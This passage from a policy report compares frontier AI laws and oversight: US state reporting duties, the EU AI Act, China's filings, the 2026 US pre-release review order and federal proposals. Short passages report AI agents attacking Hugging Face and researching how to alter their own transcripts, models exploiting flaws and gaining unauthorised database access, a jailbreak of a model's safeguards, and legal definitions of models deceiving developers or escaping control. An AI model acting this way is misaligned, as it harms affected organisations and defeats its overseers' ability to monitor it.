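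A registry could provide evidence for better laws later, despite the complaint that knowledge without power changes little. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends California's approach on the same grounds. Under that approach, companies disclose how they manage risk and government bodies can check what they say. A registry's records would also help officials identify the models to which a new law applied.

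But new laws can take years, and Heron went on sale a month after Northgate submitted its entry. To respond faster, officials would need a power that already existed when the entry arrived. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft US bill that would give them one. An official alarmed by Heron's test result could then try to stop the release instead of only warning the hospitals.

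## Reporting duties and registers now in law

Laws in California, New York, Illinois, the European Union and China require developers to give officials some of the facts that a registry of frontier models would hold. Officials can use those facts to see the market as a whole, rather than company by company, only if the reports cover every developer whose models matter and someone can compare the reports.

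### Three state laws with the same core

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed in July, becoming the first state to require yearly independent audits of large developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Parts of the Illinois law also take effect in January 2027, but large developers have until January 2028 to publish a safety framework and arrange an audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

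The three laws cover the same companies. SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, call the differences between the first two laws minor but meaningful, but consider the similarities more important.

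Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model, giving facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. A large developer must add a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also publish and follow a safety framework.

The laws largely let each company decide what its framework contains. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, SB 53 sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Two companies could therefore comply fully while using different tests and thresholds. Illinois requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable, which will make them easier to collect but no easier to compare.

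The compute threshold also leaves gaps. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad definition would burden fairly harmless models, but the current threshold of 10²⁶ operations may already make the definition too narrow, because it probably misses GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and annually after that.

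### Which risks count

All three laws define a catastrophic risk as one developer's contribution to a single event. The developer's frontier model must materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one of three ways:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
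- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

This definition excludes harm that builds up over many incidents. If criminals used AI to commit 10,000 separate frauds of $200,000 each, the total damage would be $2 billion, but no single fraud would come close to the threshold. The definition also appears to exclude a cyberattack in which a human hacker closely directs the model, however much damage it does.

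The definition suits a market with many developers in one respect. A company may disregard the risk from information already available in a similar form, but only if it is available from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. For example, it can disregard information that an attacker could find in a textbook, but not information available only from a competitor's model. This prevents a company from using the marginal risk argument to exclude a danger because other models also pose it. However, each company still assesses only its own models, and none of the laws requires anyone to combine the results.

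### Which incidents developers must report

Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

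A thief could copy the weights of a leading model without creating a reportable incident, as long as nobody had yet been hurt. An official tracking where dangerous capabilities exist would need to know about the theft itself, because the thief could pass the weights to many other people before anyone was injured.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI would have had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. Unless the attack caused an injury or more than $1 billion in damage, only the rule on deception could apply. The agents researched how to alter their own transcripts, which supports the case for reporting. But OpenAI could argue that the attack was directed at another company, or that it did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

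In their November report for Carnegie on California's law, Singer, Bateman and colleagues point out that since the law passed, models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. They say California must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The narrow definition is one reason to doubt that the state is doing so.

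In California, a developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from the time the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. Under all three laws, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

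LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that the laws do not specify what investigation should follow a report or what evidence the developer must keep. Officials might receive reports of similar incidents from three companies and still be unable to tell whether the incidents had the same cause.

The public will learn less than officials. Each state must publish a yearly report of anonymised, combined information about incidents, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. A reader might learn that there were six incidents, but not whether they all happened at one company.

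### Reports on models in internal use

Large developers must also send officials summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models, normally every three months. California lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York, state officials must agree to the change.

These summaries are the most useful part of the laws for overseeing the market, because they cover models that outside testers may never see. By the end of 2027, each state's office could hold several summaries from every large developer. Officials could then look for similar problems at different companies, or notice that one company had found a risk its competitors had not examined.

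But the laws do not require them to do this, and the summaries may be hard to compare. A developer that does a thorough assessment has a lot to summarise, while one that looks less closely can send a shorter, more reassuring document. An official who read only the summaries could wrongly conclude that the more careful developer was the more dangerous.

### The first registers of large developers

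New York and Illinois will also have something close to a registry of companies. From 1 January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists what the statement must include:

- The company's name and any other names it uses.
- The address of its main office and of its offices in New York.
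- Its main owners, which for a private company means anyone with a stake of at least 5%.
- Three people whom officials can contact.

The state will publish the list of companies without the contact details. Illinois has almost the same rules, but developers must renew their statements every year instead of every two years.

Neither statute requires the statement to name any models. If the imaginary company Northgate had enough revenue, both lists would include its name and owners, but not its model Heron or the three successful attacks in ten attempts. The lists will help officials find the right person to call at a company in an emergency, but not decide which company to call.

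Both laws let officials decide what information the statement must contain, so the states could ask for more. New York's office can also consider new reporting requirements. It might be able to turn its list of companies into a more useful registry without a new law, although a developer could challenge a demand that went well beyond the facts named in the statute.

A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. A full year without filing would cost $365,000, which is less than 0.1% of any large developer's revenue. The rule relies on companies wanting to obey the law, or on the other penalties that the two states can seek.

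### What the Illinois audits will check

The audits required by the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* should make information about each company more reliable. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the auditor's fee to the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, along with other material the auditor reasonably needs.

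Its main task is to decide whether the company has substantially complied with the law's transparency rules, including the requirement that the company follow its own framework. It must also assess the company's internal controls. It does not have to test the models or judge whether the framework is strict enough, so a company with modest promises could receive a better report than one that promised more and fell slightly short.

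Officials see less than the auditor because the developer can redact trade secrets and security details from the copy it sends to the state, and those redactions remain even if the state asks for access to the report. An auditor who worked for several developers might notice a weakness they shared, but the law provides no way to combine the findings.

### A proposal to share reports between states

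In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes sharing confidential AI safety reports securely through an existing platform for financial regulators. New York is well placed to start because its AI office is part of the state's Department of Financial Services. Narayan is particularly concerned about models used internally, and notes that most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of an unreleased OpenAI research model.

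The RAISE Act allows New York's office to send incident reports and summaries of internal risk to other governmental entities, taking into account the severity of the incident and the need for coordination. New York's public records law does not apply to a report shared this way, but a state that received one would still need to ensure that its own records law kept it confidential.

The other two laws allow less sharing. California and Illinois may send incident reports to the federal government and to bodies within their own state, but their laws do not mention sharing with other states. Their sharing rules also leave out the summaries of internal risk. New York might therefore send information through the platform and receive little in return.

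That may matter less than it seems, because the same large companies will have to report in all three places. The other 47 states would benefit most, since under these laws they would otherwise learn only what a developer or the press made public about an incident. For example, a model can harm a hospital in Ohio when the model's developer has reported trouble only to officials in California, New York and Illinois.

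The proposal is needed because each state collects reports from many developers, but no office is responsible for combining them into a national picture. Sharing the reports would let more officials see them, but it would not make companies' tests comparable or bring in developers below the compute threshold.

A federal reporting rule would be simpler, and the states have prepared for one. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three laws let developers meet certain state duties by complying with equivalent federal standards. New York would still receive copies of the incident reports that companies sent to federal officials. California and Illinois do not require these copies, so a federal rule could leave them with less information about the market even as it gave the federal government more.

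### The federal reporting rule of 2023

The US federal government briefly had broader reporting powers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, directed the Department of Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or planning to develop, models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

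Companies had to describe their training plans, the protection of their model weights and the results of their safety tests. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power. One department would therefore have learned about different developers' planned models, and the hardware available to build them, before the models were released.

The order did not give the department power to stop a model, and the tests could still have differed between companies. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalized its proposed rule on quarterly reports. None of the three state laws replaces the reports on planned training or computing clusters.

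Some members of Congress want to bring reporting back to the federal level. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes a bipartisan draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, which would apply the three states' approach nationally. The White House has tried to discourage state AI laws with a December 2025 executive order that threatened to withhold federal funding. Several states narrowed or withdrew their laws, but California, New York and Illinois did not.

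### The European Union's list of models

The EU AI Act's reporting duty applies to models as well as companies. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so a notification can arrive before training ends.

The threshold is ten times lower than in the American states, so it covers some models that the state laws do not. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities are comparable. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose such a risk, but the Commission decides.

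The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Unlike the lists in New York and Illinois, this one would identify the models that the authorities consider important. It does not have to include test results, so readers could not use it to rank the models.

The Commission can get more information than the public can. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and call on its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could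 be fined up to €300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in the American states.

The EU AI Act comes closest of these laws to overseeing the market, because a single body, the AI Office, receives the notifications, can run the same test on several models and can act on what it finds. The Act still applies its duties to each model separately and sets no limit on the models' combined risk. It also mainly concerns models that companies offer in the EU, so an American developer could keep its strongest model for internal research and the AI Office might not learn much about it.

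### China's filings

China requires companies to file many AI services with its national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Since 2022, the requirement has applied to recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Rules that took effect in August 2023 extended it to public generative AI services with the same potential and added a security assessment.

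The tests focus on a service's answers to users. Technical guidance from February 2024 lists 31 risks, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination and infringement of privacy. A company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The service must refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. It must also answer nearly all of a set of harmless questions, so a company cannot pass by making its service refuse everything.

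By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed the process, 238 of them during that year. The regulator publishes the names of the services and their providers. This public list is much longer than an American one, which covers only a few frontier developers. But the number of services is a poor measure of the number of capable models, because many companies can build services on the same model.

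Chinese authorities can compare companies under a common set of rules, which American states cannot do. The comparison shows more about content control than about a model's ability to hack a network or help make a weapon. The generative AI rules exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China, so they may not cover internal research models or downloads abroad.

### The systems compared

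| Law | What triggers it | What officials receive | Who receives it | Can they combine information across developers? | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Incident reports and summaries of internal risk | Office of Emergency Services | Yes, but the tests differ | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
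| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Same, plus company details | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Yes, and it can share reports with other governments | Penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, and power to add reporting rules |
| Illinois | Same as California | Same as New York, plus redacted audits | The state emergency agency, and the attorney general for most reports | Yes, but the tests differ | Penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations |
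| EU AI Act | Training above 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation | Notifications, incident reports, and documents on request | European Commission | Yes, and it can test models itself | Fines, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| China's filing rules | A public service that could influence opinion | Details of the algorithm and a security assessment | Cyberspace Administration of China | Yes, mainly on content | Can suspend a service |
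| US order of 2023, revoked | Planned or actual training above 10²⁶ operations, or a very large cluster | Training plans, security, test results and computing capacity | Department of Commerce | Yes, but the tests could differ | None over the release of a model |

### Are the same duties for every company enough?

If every frontier developer has to publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents, officials may not need a separate overview of the market. There are few such developers, and the public can compare their frameworks. The duties can also have effects well beyond the states that impose them. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many companies to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI opposed some earlier state efforts but endorsed the Illinois bill, calling the approach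 a kind of "reverse federalism".

There is also a practical case for starting with disclosure. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. An early law that prescribed particular tests might now require companies to run obsolete ones. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, despite federal opposition to state regulation.

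These are good reasons to begin with the same duties for every company, but weaker reasons to require nothing more. The companies must all write a framework, but they don't have to meet the same standard of safety, so a developer can face a penalty for breaking a strict promise but not for making a weak one.

Officials may also struggle to tell whether companies are keeping their promises. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check, and would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 does protect employees who report a serious danger, so whistleblowers could be a better source than the paper suggests. The Illinois audits will address part of the objection from 2028.

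Even full compliance with these duties would leave out developers below the threshold. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

According to the same law, "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". It also depends on how their models compare, how their risks combine and what companies the law doesn't cover are doing. New York's office could start by asking every large developer to name its most capable models, including those in internal use, and to report those models' results on the same tests.

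## Government review before release, and licensing

Under the laws of California, New York and Illinois, officials can penalise a developer that breaks its reporting duties, but they can't hold back a dangerous model. In June 2026, federal officials asked OpenAI to limit a release and made Anthropic withdraw a model already in public use, although the United States has no licensing law for AI models.

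### From a voluntary test to a licence

In a voluntary test, a developer lets officials examine a model and then decides for itself what to do. A review with delay adds a waiting period, after which the developer can release the model. A power to block lets officials stop a particular release. Under a licence, the developer may not release the model until officials agree.

Suppose Northgate, the imaginary company from the registry example, is ready to sell its model Heron in July. Heron completed three of ten simulated attacks on a company network.

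| Arrangement | If the result alarms officials | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary test | They can warn Northgate, which still decides | Heron goes on sale in July |
| Review with a 30-day delay | They have 30 days to warn hospitals | Heron goes on sale in August |
| Power to block | They can order Northgate to hold Heron back | Heron goes on sale in July |
| Licence | They can refuse permission | Heron does not go on sale |

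The last column matters most if the government has few experts. An understaffed office that can block releases will let some dangerous models through, while one that issues licences will delay harmless ones.

CAISI's agreements with five American developers are voluntary tests. The arrangement President Trump ordered in June adds a delay.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had unusually strong hacking abilities, and the White House began preparing an order on frontier models. Trump rejected a draft in May. Lawfare reports fears that even a voluntary review could turn into licensing, slow American development and give China the lead. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, according to BGR Group (2026), and some industry officials had pushed for 14 days. The order that Trump signed on 2 June allows up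 to 30 days.

The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out this process:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capability. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still developing meets the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, decides after consulting other officials.
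3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose these partners together. One purpose of their early access is to protect critical infrastructure, which elsewhere in the order includes rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

The developer can decline at every step. The order also states that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models.

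Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the public may wait longer than 30 days, because the 30 days come before partners get access. Just Security notes that the order does not expressly state the purpose of the 30 days, although press coverage suggests that officials would use them to find and address weaknesses. The order also does not specify what happens if officials conclude that a model is too dangerous to release.

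A developer that takes part has few rights. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says that officials have no deadline for replying, need to share results only "as appropriate", and work from secret evidence that a developer would struggle to challenge. The order does not penalize developers that stay out, but they may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, according to *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues.

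The clause against licensing is also narrow, because it limits only the powers that this part of the order creates. Wilson Sonsini notes that the clause does not mention export controls, and that a model designated for its cyber capability would be a strong candidate for them. A company that volunteers its model for testing could therefore give officials the evidence they need to restrict the model.

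### A secret test of one capability

The benchmark covers only cyber capability. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not meet the threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of a shift from the broader safety concerns of President Biden's 2023 order towards security.

Cyber capability is a sensible place for government review to start, because testers can run an exploit on an isolated computer to see whether it works, but they can't safely make a pathogen to find out whether a model's instructions are correct. A body responsible for the whole market would also need ways to judge biological risks and loss of control.

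Keeping the test questions secret prevents them from entering training data, but that doesn't justify hiding the rules for choosing trusted partners or how long a decision should take.

The NSA's double role is harder to defend. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the agency's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for funding. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners.

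Using these centres would also help with the government's shortage of expertise. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, says the Trump administration had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts it needed. CAISI has also had trouble keeping leaders. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that one director was pushed out after four days. The order directs agencies to expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists but relies on existing budgets.

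### Anthropic's models go offline

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government directed Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic turned both models off for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

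The reason for the directive is disputed. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details, but that it understood officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It says the demonstration it reviewed found a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an unnamed senior official blamed Anthropic's response to problems with the release. Anthropic put its name to a more detailed account, but it had a strong interest in playing down the problem.

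Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic tested its safeguards with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others for thousands of hours in total. This cooperation did not prevent an order after the release.

The directive also treated a problem that may have been market-wide as specific to one company. If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, the directive removed little hacking capability from public use. Officials could have checked Anthropic's claim by giving the same task to several companies' models.

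Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June. It told Anthropic by letter that a licence was "no longer required" to export the models or give foreign nationals access, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The two models had needed a licence for 18 days, though only for foreign access. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments before Commerce lifted the controls. A select group of government-approved organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 the week before the controls ended, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

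### OpenAI limits GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were still restricted, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, published on 26 June, confirms that the government had asked for the limited release. OpenAI objected to the process becoming "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders, but accepted it as the quickest route to a wide release.

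It is less certain whether OpenAI needed permission. The company wrote that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved around 20 partners. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The process was close to a licence if OpenAI could not launch without the government's approval, but a review with delay if the company was only keeping officials informed.

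### The framework agreed in August

The executive order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework with developers. Companies at a White House meeting on 4 August agreed to the framework, according to Fortune (2026), but the administration did not publish it. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. An official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

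What outsiders know of the framework comes mainly from unnamed people who attended or heard about the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on the day of the meeting, gives the fullest account:

- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term.
- It leaves out open models, and nothing in it restricts them once their developers have released them.
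- During the 30-day review, the government would keep models in high-security environments and record who used them.
- Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review.

The term "national security risks" is undefined and could include biological weapons, so developers can't be sure whether the framework covers more than the order's cyber benchmark.

In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) added that the framework has no process for publicly reporting incidents that an advanced model causes before its release. The attack on Hugging Face in July, mostly by copies of an unreleased OpenAI model, was such an incident.

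The same article reported that people at the August meeting could not scan or photograph the document, so even the companies that saw it are partly relying on memory. Companies that were not invited know less, and Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. This supports part of the worry about regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they are meant to control. A large developer that has read the rules can plan its launches around them, while a new competitor has to guess. Publishing the framework would remove that advantage without revealing the secret tests.

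It is also unclear which companies take part. The NSA's deputy director did not name them in August (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). A voluntary framework will probably not give the NSA the access to "all" AI models that it wants.

The table places each arrangement on the scale and separates what documents show from what the press has reported.

| US arrangement | Place on the scale | Evidence |
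|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements | Voluntary test | Official announcements |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary review with a delay of up to 30 days | Official text |
| Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Power to block, used after release | Anthropic's statement and the Commerce letter, though the reasons are in dispute |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | Review with delay, or something close to a licence | OpenAI's statement for the request, press reports for the approval |
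| August framework | Voluntary review with delay | Mainly unnamed sources |

### Is it licensing in practice?

Conner (2026) calls these arrangements a "de facto AI model licensing system" in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare. He lists several things the public still did not know in October, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

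Conner had set out his reasons in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the administration's steps together gave the president control over the standards that models must meet, who can use them early and when the public can have them, though no single step created a licensing regime. The controls on Anthropic also served as a threat to everyone else. Two weeks later OpenAI accepted a limited release, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been planning open access.

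The timing supports Conner's argument but does not prove that fear of export controls changed OpenAI's decision. OpenAI had other reasons to cooperate, since it was helping the administration develop the framework. Both cases also date from June, before the framework was complete, so they are better evidence of what officials will do without agreed rules than of how officials apply the rules now. In *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, published days before the framework was final, Hess (2026) still listed whether it was truly voluntary among the open questions.

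The pressure on leading American developers can fairly be called "licensing", but it is less orderly than the word suggests. A normal licensing law has published criteria, applies to every company in the same position and lets an applicant appeal. The administration has shown that it can block a model and that companies will wait if it asks them to. This arrangement is less predictable for developers than a licence, and it protects the public less because it does not reach developers that officials overlook.

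Secret criteria also make favouritism hard to detect. Conner imagines the administration naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. He has no evidence that this has happened, and he accepts that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos. He proposes a law giving the president temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

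### Would review hand the lead to China?

Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. That fear was one reason the May draft failed. The size of the effect depends on whether developers keep working during the review.

Suppose the best Chinese models are four months behind the best public American ones, and every American model now waits 30 days before release. If American developers keep training new models during the wait, each release comes a month later than it otherwise would. The public lead falls from four months to three, but doesn't shrink further with each new model. The 90 days in the May draft would have cut the lead to one month.

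The true loss could be smaller, because a Chinese company that trains its models on the outputs of public American models would also have to wait for their release. It could be larger if trusted partners kept a model to themselves for several more months.

The framework's exemption for open models is another problem. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), says the framework was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen" because it depends on voluntary cooperation. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, thinks the exemption could even help Chinese open-source companies.

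The exemption also covers American open-weight models. Review before release would be particularly useful for these because nobody can recall them afterwards, whereas officials can withdraw a closed model if they discover a problem later, as they did with Fable 5.

The administration has considered other measures against Chinese models. One would let American companies host the models only if the companies guaranteed their security and accepted liability for breaches. Another would put the models' developers on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Both could make Chinese models harder to use in the United States.

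### Six companies make the same promise

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a plan with four points. Its layers of control run from the people who work on a model up to the company's board:

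- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment.
- **Staff with authority.** The people responsible for oversight have enough power to keep models from hacking or entering systems they should not.
- **Outside assessment.** Third parties evaluate the company.
- **Board review.** An independent committee of the board examines internal reports on how well the controls are working.

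The second layer addresses a real weakness. Duball cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the meeting, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the attack on Hugging Face. But under the accord, a company that ignored such concerns again would answer mainly to its own board.

The White House announced no way to enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". He named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can pursue companies that mislead consumers about their practices.

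In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord a positive step towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves questions open. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a start. It could be useful if the outside assessments are thorough and the companies publish them.

However, even if all six companies keep their word and each is well supervised, the commitment does not provide oversight of the industry as a whole. Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and the Chinese developers have promised nothing under it. Each board committee looks at one company, and nobody is responsible for comparing the six sets of findings or estimating the companies' combined risk.

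Unlike six separate promises, a joint promise can ease each company's fear of losing ground to less careful competitors. This will last only if each company can tell whether the others are keeping the promise. Published assessments that used the same tests would help, and a regulator could also compare the results.

### Proposals for federal rules

Trump opposes federal legislation on frontier AI, and Congress has not agreed on any. The main proposals differ in what would bring a developer or model under the rules and in what would happen once it was covered.

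| Proposal | What it would apply to | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Frontier developers | National duties, stricter for larger developers |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | Models that pose a "severe risk" | Evaluations, whistleblower provisions and liability |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation's framework, 2026 | Firms that use AI to develop new models | Disclosure of the role AI plays |
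| Amodei's plan, November 2026 | Frontier developers | Risk assessments, outside testing, a power to block training and a waiting period |
| Sanders-Casar bill, September 2026 | Superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits | A ban, and a pause in advanced development |

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk using the same thresholds of casualties and damage as the state laws. It adds help with a cyber weapon to the states' list of dangers, so an attack that a human hacker closely directed could count.

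Another change could weaken the bill by requiring developers to consider help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available". Unless the bill rules out comparisons with other AI models, as the state laws do, a developer could argue that help from a rival's public model is already "publicly available". Accepting that argument would bring marginal risk into the law's definition of danger.

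The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that OpenAI's blueprint does not define "severe risk", although the term triggers several of its provisions. CAISI would develop the missing tests later, together with the companies it was measuring. The institute compares this with a 2022 US law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years after the law passed, officials had still not settled which incidents must be reported.

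Letting companies help design the tests risks regulatory capture, since they could favour tests that their own models would pass. But officials need the companies' knowledge of how their models work. Officials could take technical advice from several developers and have independent assessors choose the final tests and thresholds.

Amodei's plan would give the government more power than the FRONTIER Act's transparency-style duties would. The government could block risky training, even of models that a company never intended to release. Outside testers would examine models, and some evaluators would work inside the companies. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would slow development itself, unlike a delay before public release.

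Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The suspicion is reasonable, because Amodei's company, Anthropic, would probably find the rules easier to follow than a smaller rival would. However, the rules would also bind Anthropic, and the leading developer has the most to lose from a waiting period. Limiting the rules to frontier developers would protect small companies, and giving the decisions to people with no financial tie to the industry would address much of the remaining concern.

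In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate halt. An international effort would address the fear of losing ground better than a purely American rule could, but it would work only if China took part and each side could check the other.

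The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes furthest. It would impose the ban and the pause and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A ban avoids the need to judge each company's safeguards, but someone would still have to decide which models had the precursor traits. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that is already in use. If so, officials would also have to decide what to do about existing models.

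### The case for and against a licence

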